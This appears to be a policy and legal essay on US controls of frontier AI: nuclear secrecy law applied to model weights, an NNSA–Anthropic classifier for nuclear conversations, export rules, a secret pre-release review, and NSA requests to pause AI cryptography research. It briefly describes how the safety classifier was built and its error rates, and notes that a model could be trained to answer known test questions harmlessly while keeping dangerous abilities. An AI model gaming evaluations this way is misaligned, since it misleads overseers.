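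The Department of Energy's procedure is another obstacle, because its Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally decide whether private work is restricted data. That was workable for a laser enrichment process that took years to develop, but it is hard to imagine for a chatbot that might give a thousand users differently worded answers overnight. Export law has a similar problem. According to a Just Security article, frontier models can probably generate export-controlled technical data, but the controls suit separate transfers of fixed information between known parties.

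Enforcement can also give secrets away. AI models get technical details wrong, and a developer whose staff have never seen a real weapon design can't easily spot the errors. If officials demanded that the developer remove one answer but ignored another, they would reveal which was closer to the truth. The Argonne scientists made a similar complaint during the *Progressive* case.

### Could a file of weights be born secret?

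Zhang and Henderson go further and suggest that an open-weight model might be born secret if its weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve. The secrecy would begin when the information entered the weights, and might cover all of them or only those that encode the information. If a developer could stop the model from revealing the information, only the outputs would be secret. A company that runs its own model can filter the outputs, but a developer can do little to filter them once it has published the weights, so open-weight models would face the stricter rule.

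That result makes practical sense, but it is hard to derive from the Act. Information becomes restricted data because of its subject, and locking it in a safe doesn't change its status. A filter affects whether a company communicates the information, but the file still contains it. If retrievable secrets make a published file restricted data, the same file on the company's private server must be restricted data too, and the company's engineers are handling it without security clearances. Treating the release of the weights as communication would be a simpler way to reach the same result. The department has said that the Act doesn't prohibit mere possession, so a company that kept its weights to itself wouldn't have broken any rule.

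How the model arrives at its answer should also matter. One model may have memorised a leaked document, in which case its weights work like a copy that is hard to search. Another may have learned only ordinary physics but be able to work out a design when asked. In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory treated the three physicists' bomb design as secret, but not the public literature they had read or their general knowledge of physics. A model that can derive a design is more like the physicists than the design. If the ability to derive a secret were enough, the Act would cover every sufficiently capable general-purpose model, including one nobody had asked about weapons. A court would probably want clearer words from Congress before reading the Act that broadly.

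Zhang and Henderson recognise the distinction but don't resolve it. They want the government to test open models for nuclear information already in the weights, and to evaluate AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by doing research with software tools. They thought the Act was becoming more relevant as models approached the ability of undergraduate physicists such as John Aristotle Phillips. The leading models have since passed that level, so the harder case, in which a model reasons its way to a secret, is now more important.

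### A developer's warnings as evidence

A person commits the main disclosure offence only if they have at least "reason to believe" that somebody will use the data to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. AI companies often warn the public about their own products. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were substantially closer to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks it had warned about a year earlier. Zhang and Henderson think the government could cite such warnings to show that a developer had reason to believe its model's nuclear answers could harm the country. As they read the *Progressive* ruling, Warren more or less assumed the magazine had the required state of mind once he had found the information dangerous.

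A general warning is weak evidence for a prosecutor. It shows that a company knew models of this kind might become dangerous, but the government would have to connect that knowledge to particular data and a harmful use of it. To grant a preliminary injunction, Warren needed to find only that the government would probably win, whereas a criminal jury would have to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt. The government would have a much better case against a company that tested a model, learned from federal experts that its bomb instructions were sound, and published the weights anyway.

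Using warnings in this way would also give developers a reason not to test their models or publish the results. A developer that never tested its models for nuclear knowledge would leave prosecutors with less evidence than one that tested them carefully and published what it found. Congress could reduce the problem by barring prosecutors from using results that a developer reports voluntarily.

### What states could still do

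In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain mass-casualty harms involving their models, including harms from nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden parts of the bill anyway, because Congress may have reserved all regulation of nuclear information for the federal government and the Act has no clause preserving state law.

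That is possible, but the Supreme Court has not always read the Act so broadly. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. By the same reasoning, a state law that made developers pay damages after a disaster might survive, even if a state could not license nuclear answers in advance. The Act also gives courts no grounds to strike down state rules on biological or chemical weapons.

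### The nuclear filter

Zhang and Henderson end by doubting that information controls are the right tool. Morland and Phillips both put together sensitive accounts from largely public material, without an AI model. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if an average person can soon use a model to do the same, governments should perhaps concentrate on what happens after somebody has the information. The history of proliferation supports them, because the difficulty of obtaining plutonium and enriched uranium stopped more would-be nuclear powers than secrecy did.

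Meanwhile, the government and Anthropic have worked out an arrangement that doesn't require a court to decide any of these questions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (21 August 2025) reported that the two had built a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

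The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) couldn't reveal its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to reveal its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons questions from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300.

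The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. This is a good result, but the figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would still have a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80.

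Even small error rates matter because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but with a 2% false alarm rate it would also flag roughly 20,000 innocent ones. Something like this happened on a smaller scale after the release, when news from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. Anthropic found that a second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly recognised these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

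This arrangement depends on cooperation, as the Atomic Energy Commission's dealings with *Scientific American* did in 1950. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers, but they can decline, and people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave the filter out. Zhang and Henderson worry that private conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories but not for the smaller developers that follow. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure that anyone can use.

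### Classifying research and licensing releases

No federal law makes AI research secret from birth. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), Mark and Scher examined whether Congress could pass one, and whether it could require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Scher's research group, which published the paper, calls the analysis a starting point for future work. The paper usefully distinguishes between the two policies, because the government would have to prove different things in court for each.

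Classifying a document does not by itself stop an outsider from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and the government still had to ask the courts to stop newspapers from publishing them. If Congress let officials classify private AI research, the government would likewise need court orders against researchers who refused to keep their work secret. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such an order as a classic prior restraint and to apply Justice Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

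They think only hard evidence would be enough. In 1979 the government could point to weapons that had already destroyed two cities, but AI has not caused a comparable catastrophe. Even a convincing forecast of one might fail the test if it concerned an algorithmic insight. Suppose a researcher discovers how to train a model at half the cost. Before that discovery could kill anyone, somebody would have to read the paper, train a more dangerous model, and release it or lose control of it, and then somebody would have to misuse it. The harm could be enormous, but a judge could hardly call it direct or immediate.

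Congress could instead punish researchers after they publish. A criminal penalty is not a prior restraint, although a court would still have to weigh it against the First Amendment. At trial, prosecutors may also have to disclose more secrets to prove that the defendant revealed one. For this reason, Mark and Scher note, officials often prefer to deal with leaks through internal discipline.

The government has much more power over people who agree to keep secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without clearing it first. The same kind of agreement could bind a company that accepted security clearances in return for government help, as Aschenbrenner proposed. It would be harder to restrict universities and foreign or independent researchers who had signed nothing.

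Mark and Scher call licensing the release of models an administrative prior restraint. Under such a scheme, the government does not have to prove that each release would surely cause disaster, but it needs clear standards for approving and refusing licenses, along with the *Freedman* safeguards of prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged lacked nearly all of these.

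The government might avoid some of those requirements. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in its parks without the full set of safeguards, because officials issued the permits without regard to what anyone planned to say. Courts call such a rule content-neutral and usually apply intermediate scrutiny, upholding the rule if it serves an important purpose and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule that depends on the message faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn restriction.

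Safety tests for AI models could fall on either side of this line. Testing whether a model will break into a computer without permission looks like a test of conduct, while testing whether it will explain how to make a virus more contagious depends on the content of its answer. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule could survive even the stricter standard. They cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said a restriction needs to be narrowly tailored, not "perfectly tailored". They suggest that regulators build on the lists of high-risk abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic already use in their safety policies.

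### Why an agency can't do this alone

Mark and Scher argue that no existing agency has clear authority to license frontier models or classify AI research. The Supreme Court has made it riskier for an agency to stretch an old law to cover a new problem. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use general words in the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity supply away from coal. An agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle a question of such economic and political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

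President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct supplies towards national defence. No court had ruled against the order by the time President Trump revoked it. But the law is mostly about getting the government what it needs, and Mark and Scher doubt that it would support a ban on releasing model weights, which are neither scarce nor a material.

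Export law gives the government more power than this account suggests. Congress has authorised controls on technology that leaves the country, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order saying that nothing in its section on the subject created a mandatory licensing requirement. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the export rules exempt software that is already widely distributed. The rules are therefore a poor basis for controlling open weights and a worse one for classifying domestic research.

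Mark and Scher also want Congress to help whatever agency it chooses act faster. A major regulation normally goes through up to 90 days of White House review, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days or more, and another review of up to 90 days. Getting permission to send companies a standard questionnaire can take more than 200 days. A model might be obsolete by then, so they propose exempting the agency from these steps.

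This concern is reasonable, but developers also use public comment to learn what a vague standard means and persuade the agency to fix it. If Congress removed that step, the agency would have to write clear standards without much help from the people who must follow them, and a court might strike down the rules for vagueness. Congress could compromise by letting the agency act at once on an urgent danger, but making its rule expire unless it completes the normal process within a year.

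### Are model weights speech?

Congress could regulate model weights more freely if they were not speech. Rozenshtein thinks they generally are not, because people rarely use them to express ideas to one another. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who imagined explaining a new padlock by handing somebody the lock to take apart. That person may learn more about how the lock works than any book could teach, but that doesn't make the lock speech. If it did, robbing a bank would also be protected, because it shows people how to rob a bank.

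Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, extended the argument to safety laws in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that no human writes model weights and hardly anyone can read them. They thought a bill like SB 1047 would be constitutional because it regulated weights for what they could do. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which a state may enforce even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But they accepted that a state would lose in court if it rejected developers' safety certificates without reading them, or banned AI systems from criticising the government.

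Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model's weights are data that represent an enormous body of human writing. People choose that writing and decide how much each part should count. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can be expression, even when an algorithm does much of the compiling. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, so its developers have expressed a point of view.

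Paradis also answers the objection that nobody can read the weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the numbers in a digital photograph either, yet the First Amendment protects the music and the picture. This is a good reply to the claim that unreadable files can never be speech, but the comparison is limited because a photograph's file exists to reproduce one image that somebody chose, while a language model's weights are meant to produce answers to questions its developers never considered.

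The two sides disagree about code as well as weights. Rozenshtein thinks academic research and readable source code have a stronger claim to protection than weights. Mark and Scher agree, since engineers discuss training methods in papers and programming languages. Paradis gives weights the stronger protection and thinks courts will usually treat algorithms as instructions, which governments have more freedom to restrict. A scientific paper on training methods would be hard to classify under either view, because a paper is speech under both. This is a problem for supporters of the nuclear model, because the algorithmic insights that most resemble atomic science are also the part of AI that the First Amendment protects best.

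Scholars still disagree about how far the First Amendment protects model weights and outputs. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, side with Rozenshtein and treat sharing weights as conduct. Salib places outputs in categories that the First Amendment protects less strongly, such as tools that help people speak. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, replies that readers have rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The American who was sent *Peking Review* could win whether or not its foreign publisher had First Amendment rights. Barthold also criticises a federal judge in Florida who declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's words as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The case later settled.

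Rozenshtein is more persuasive about ordinary safety rules, because most people download weights to use them. But Paradis is right that a government could manipulate opinion by deciding which models people may have. A law that bans models for their political output should face strict scrutiny even if the weights themselves are only numbers. Banning models that can guide a novice through making a virus is different, because the purpose is unrelated to opinion. The reason for a restriction may therefore matter more than whether a court considers the weights speech.

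### What courts did with terrorism training and nuclear software

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the best modern case for supporters of controls. An American group wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil organisations how to settle disputes peacefully. The State Department had listed both as terrorist groups, and federal law made it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training and expert advice. The American group sued before teaching anything. The government argued that the law regulated conduct, but the Supreme Court applied a more demanding standard because the group would break the law by communicating a message. The Court still upheld the law, by six votes to three.

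The government did not have to show that the lessons would lead to an attack. The justices accepted that even peaceful help could free a group's other resources for violence, and they gave considerable weight to the judgment of Congress and the executive. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could support AI rules, since a dangerous open-weight model might also help terrorists overcome a shortage of resources. They think courts would accept this argument more readily for biological weapons than for more speculative risks, such as humans losing control of an AI system.

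But the ruling is narrower than they suggest. The law covered only help that people knowingly gave to a listed organisation or under its direction. The justices said they were not approving limits on independent speech, even speech that happened to benefit terrorists. *Holder* would clearly allow the prosecution of a developer that trained a model for a terrorist group. Publishing the same weights for the whole world is much closer to independent speech, which the ruling did not cover.

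*United States v. Alavi*, a 2008 case in Arizona, involved software more directly. Prosecutors charged an engineer with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, and he argued that they could not charge him because code is speech. The trial judge let the charges stand. That defence would probably also fail for someone who secretly sent frontier weights to a foreign military, since the weights would be useful for running the model rather than for reading. The case gives weaker support to a ban on publication, because the ruling came from a single trial judge and concerned an export rather than a scientist offering work to everyone.

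Courts have sometimes restricted publication too. As Rozenshtein recounts, the Second Circuit held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that a program for defeating DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. If preventing film piracy can justify such an order, preventing a pandemic surely can. But an order against distributing a language model's weights would restrict far more lawful activity, because a language model has thousands of functions, while the DVD program had one main function.

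### Writing a law that works either way

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Ben Vagle says he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections in either case. The system may then survive if courts later decide that weights are speech, and if they decide otherwise, the government will have given developers somewhat more protection than it had to.

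This is probably good advice. Suppose Congress required a licence to publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability. The statute could list the dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice substantial help with a pandemic virus, and give the licensing agency 60 days to test for them. If the agency wanted to refuse a licence, it would have to go to a judge within another week and prove that the model had one of those abilities. The developer could challenge the evidence with its own experts. Officials could not refuse a licence because of the political views in a model's output or its country of origin.

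The protections would still have drawbacks. Sixty days may be too short to discover what a new model can do, especially if users later find better ways to draw out its abilities. And if the evidence included classified biology, a judge would have to choose between experts whose reasons the public could not see, as Warren did. The judge could appoint independent scientists with clearances, which Warren declined to do.

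The export letter that the government sent Anthropic in 2026 shows why the standards need to be in writing. Rozenshtein called it "standardless". The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override for any attempt to restrict a model. Those demands partly overlap with the safeguards the Supreme Court required of film censors in 1965.

Developers would also have rights other than free speech. The government can't take away a company's property without a fair procedure, and a finished model may have cost a great deal to train. Mark and Scher therefore advise Congress to specify when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. A company that knew before training that it might not get a licence would have less reason to complain than one that learned afterwards.

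### Conditions on government money

The oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC) avoids much of this trouble because it works through conditions on funding. A virologist who dislikes the rules can refuse the grant and publish whatever the law otherwise permits. The government can stop paying without getting an injunction or proving that the experiment would cause a disaster. It could attach similar conditions to AI grants, for example by requiring a university to review a model trained on data about dangerous viruses before sharing the weights.

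The law limits the conditions the government can attach to its funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make American charities adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight HIV. The government may decide what its own programme pays for, but it has less power over what recipients say with money from elsewhere. An AI rule that controlled only the funded project would therefore be fairly safe in court, but one that forbade a university to publish any sensitive AI research, including work paid for by a company, would be much easier to challenge.

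The larger problem is that investors, not research grants, pay for most frontier AI, so few of its developers would fear losing a grant.

Federal contracts give officials somewhat more influence, because many AI companies want to sell to the government and value the NNSA's secure testing. The government could require its suppliers to protect their weights or screen users for nuclear questions. But it can't use contracts to punish companies for their opinions. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that in August 2026 a judge barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government, because the rules punished the company for protected speech. Officials would also have no such influence over a developer that wants neither grants nor contracts, such as a foreign company that publishes its weights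 online.

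## Which precedent do actual AI controls follow?

Since January 2025 the American government has put model weights on an export list and then abandoned the rule. It has also invited companies to submit new models for secret tests, restricted two models by letter, and asked at least three companies to stop studying how to break encryption. Congress wrote none of these measures. The earliest resembled the encryption rules of the 1990s, with published terms. The later ones have borrowed more from nuclear secrecy, usually without the kind of law that supports it.

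### The 2025 rule on model weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned where companies could ship advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the Commerce Department's export list for the first time. The rule covered privately held weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations). Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to companies based outside a group of closely allied countries, and officials would normally have refused it.

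This used the same mechanism as the encryption controls but set a clearer standard. A company could tell from its own training records whether it needed a licence, whereas Bernstein had to ask the State Department whether Snuffle was a munition.

A compute threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than the danger it poses. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Aschenbrenner assumed, a developer could, two years later, match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth as many and without needing a licence. The old list of dangerous biological agents had a similar fault because it left out coronaviruses.

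The rule did not cover published weights. A developer would have needed a licence to give a frontier model to an Indian company, but could have posted the same file online without one. Export rules generally exempt published information, and restricting publication would have revived the free-speech arguments of the 1990s. Officials also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. No open-weight model was then known to have passed the threshold.

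The rule also exempted closed-weight models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. On this point it was more permissive than Clinton's 1996 encryption order, in which he declared that exports could do harm even when foreign buyers could get a comparable product elsewhere.

Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told staff not to enforce it. The Commerce Department objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. Both objections were mainly about chips. The controls on weights never restrained anyone, so they provide almost no evidence of whether they would have worked.

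### A voluntary review with secret tests

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Developers give the government early access, and officials test the models on classified benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that measure what a model can do). The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

The timing of this review resembles the oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC), in which a committee looks at risky work before it goes ahead. But AI developers have no public list like the government's seven effects of concern, which a biologist can compare with a planned experiment.

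The secrecy of AI controls follows the nuclear precedent, though the nuclear system is more open about its own rules. Anyone can read the Atomic Energy Act's definition of restricted data and learn that bomb designs are secret. With AI, the government has withheld the framework as well as the tests. In October, four months after the order, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as still unreleased. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Foreign sharing matters because British government testers have examined some American models before release. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

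There is good reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer who had seen them could train a model to answer those questions harmlessly while leaving its other dangerous abilities intact, and some questions about weapons would reveal secrets. Neither reason justifies hiding from a company's competitors, or from Congress, how long a review takes, which models need one, and what happens to a model that fails. The National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a usable list of warning signs without revealing any bomb designs.

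The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, as the 2025 rule did, so two administrations that disagreed about most of AI policy made the same exception. If the purpose is to catch dangerous models before they spread, this exempts the models that most need to be covered, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

OpenAI and Anthropic were making a version of this argument to policymakers in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Researchers and startups replied that broad access to AI is essential for competition and science. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was also among the critics. Both companies sell access to closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but doesn't make the point about recall any less true. A more practical defence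 of the exception is that a Chinese developer would ignore a voluntary American review, so reviewing open models would mostly burden American ones.

### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restriction that summer.

Export law suits this kind of sudden action because the Commerce Department can write to a single company and tell it that something it was free to export now needs a licence. It sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022, covering sales of two advanced chips to China. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and the usual kind of court review. Officials worried about a new model can therefore act within days instead of waiting months for an ordinary regulation.

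Of the measures taken in 2026, this one had the firmest statute behind it, but it was a letter to one company and, unlike the encryption rules, gave nobody else a rule to read. Bernstein could look up encryption on the munitions list, ask for a ruling on Snuffle, and take the answer to court as an example of how officials applied a general rule. A competitor about to finish a similar model could not learn from the letter which abilities had caused the trouble or what safeguards might have avoided it. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" for this reason.

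The Nvidia case shows how the department could act quickly by letter and still make the rules clear to everyone. Six weeks after writing to Nvidia, it published a general rule with technical thresholds that applied to every chip company.

The letter also made the voluntary review seem less voluntary, because a company deciding whether to hand over its next model now knew that the government could restrict the model anyway. Cryptographers had a similar worry in 1980, when the NSA asked for their cooperation while holding powers over exports and patents.

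### What the NSA asked for

The most secretive of the new measures concerns encryption again, but this time the government wants to restrict research on breaking it.

Much of the internet's security depends on RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. Both use calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. With RSA, a computer multiplies two very large prime numbers, and an attacker would have to recover them from the product. Sabin and Olson explain in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (2026) that people trust most modern encryption simply because decades of attempts to break it have failed. That record is a weaker reason for trust now that AI systems also make such attempts.

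*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the government that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They told both the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

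VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

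The agency was also considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would have to limit their customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA had shown the proposals to AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the government meant them as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

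According to Geo News, the news site The Information reported a pause at OpenAI on 30 November, and the *New York Times* reported the NSA's role on 3 December. Between those reports, on 2 December, NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The agency explained that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) It did not mention any restriction on research. Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day, and federal agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

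Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards.

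On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping AI companies protect themselves from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). Its statement and the press reports could both be accurate, since an agency might ask companies to stop one line of research while welcoming faster progress on everything else.

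### On what authority?

None of the reports mentions a law that would let the NSA order a pause. The companies seem to have agreed to a request. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the White House Accord when he called on the companies to act responsibly. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made in September.

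If a company refused, the government would have trouble finding a law that applied. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover cryptography. Ordinary classification, under the order President Obama signed in 2009, applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. That would not normally include a theorem that a company's model proved on the company's own computers. Officials could gain control through a contract, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with KMS Industries. Patent secrecy would help only if somebody applied for a patent.

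Export law looks most promising. The Commerce Department's list already includes tools designed to break encryption and the technology for developing them. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, so the department might require licences for foreign staff, which would achieve part of what the NSA wants from clearances. But the export rules exempt published research, and they give the NSA no general right to see an American company's mathematics first.

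Clearances would cause particular trouble because American AI companies employ foreign experts all over the world. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work once it was classified. Born secrecy has the same result, as Quist noticed, but in the nuclear case Congress at least passed a law that produces it.

So far the government has not needed one, because the companies have mostly cooperated. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case in which the government was right to decide how companies did the work and who saw the results. But Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major industry players and independent experts argued that controls on research would damage national security.

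### The comparison with 1981

The voluntary review of cryptography papers in the early 1980s is an obvious precedent, since the same agency asked for the same kind of restraint. That arrangement was considerably milder and covered only articles awaiting publication, not the research itself. Disputes would go to a panel of advisers, and an author could still publish unless a court intervened.

The 2026 requests reportedly covered the research itself. There is no sign of an outside panel or an appeal, and the researchers' frustration reached the public only through anonymous sources. The government also had fewer people to persuade than in 1981, when the NSA needed the cooperation of cryptographers at many universities. The most capable models now belong to a few companies, each of which may need the government's goodwill for its next release.

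A closer match is the Atomic Energy Commission's request in the 1960s that four companies stop their centrifuge research. All four complied. This was also a quiet request to a few companies, and it also stopped the research as well as its publication. But the Commission could cite the words "all data" in the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA has no similar legal basis for cryptography, because Congress never gave it the authority Inman asked for.

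Reuters compared the NSA's proposals with the export fight of the 1990s and judged that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American control on cryptography since then. The comparison is fair on severity, but the two policies restrict nearly opposite things. In the 1990s the government tried to limit a tool that protects its users, whereas a method for breaking RSA would expose them. An important argument against the old rules, that they left people less secure, therefore does not apply to the method itself, but it still applies to much of the research. Cryptographers learn which systems are safe by trying to break them, and a ban on trying would leave the public relying on encryption that nobody had properly tested.

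The table sets each measure beside its closest precedent.

| Measure | Closest precedent | Legal basis | What the precedent had that this lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule on model weights | Export licence, as for encryption | Export law | Little, since its terms were public |
| 2026 review before release | DURC review, with secret criteria as for nuclear data | Executive order, with voluntary participation | Published categories of risk |
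| Restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control, as for encryption | Export law | A general rule that other companies could read |
| NSA request to pause research | Atomic Energy Commission's request over centrifuges | None named | A statute to argue from |
| NSA's proposed clearances and first look | Secrecy rules for nuclear data | None named | A statute and a declassification procedure |

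VandeHei's report suggests that the last two rows may be part of a larger system. It says the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". A voluntary review that rejects models works like a licensing system. VandeHei could not find out why officials keep the review hidden.

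### The case for secrecy and speed

The government's best argument is that this secret has a clear purpose and a fix is already available. Organisations can replace vulnerable encryption with the post-quantum standards, but this takes time, and if the attack leaked early it would hurt everyone who had not finished. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems in several years, but now aim to do so in the first half of 2027. A government that keeps the method secret while others replace their encryption is doing roughly what software companies do when they withhold the details of a bug until a fix is ready.

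A public process might also reveal the information it was meant to protect. When the government sued *The Progressive*, its court statements helped confirm that Morland had understood how the hydrogen bomb worked. Similarly, a proposed regulation forbidding research on one approach to factoring would alert foreign mathematicians who had not thought of it.

There are also real reasons to act quickly. The companies' models improved over a single summer, and a discovery of this kind becomes a target for spies as soon as it exists. Sabin and Olson say this applies even to companies that disclose their breakthroughs responsibly. VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis, so its intervention looks like "smart, proactive thinking".

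That may be right about the pause, but the companies seem uneasy about slowing research for long. Their joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also held for cryptography, a complete halt would already have used up about two-thirds of the lead.

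The NSA also has conflicting jobs here, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. If it saw every important discovery first, it could warn the public quickly about a new attack on RSA, or it could keep the attack for its own use while everyone else remained exposed. Its warning in December is some evidence that it takes protecting communications seriously, but the public shouldn't have to infer the policy from one episode. In 2017 the government published its criteria for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for intelligence work, and it could do the same for mathematical weaknesses.

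The reasons for secrecy apply to the method of attack and perhaps to some test questions, but not to the rules for deciding who can stop a company's research. A statute could specify which official may order a pause, how many weeks it may last, and which judge must approve an extension, without mentioning factoring. Inman's 1979 proposal for powers over cryptography included court approval and other safeguards, but Congress did not adopt it.

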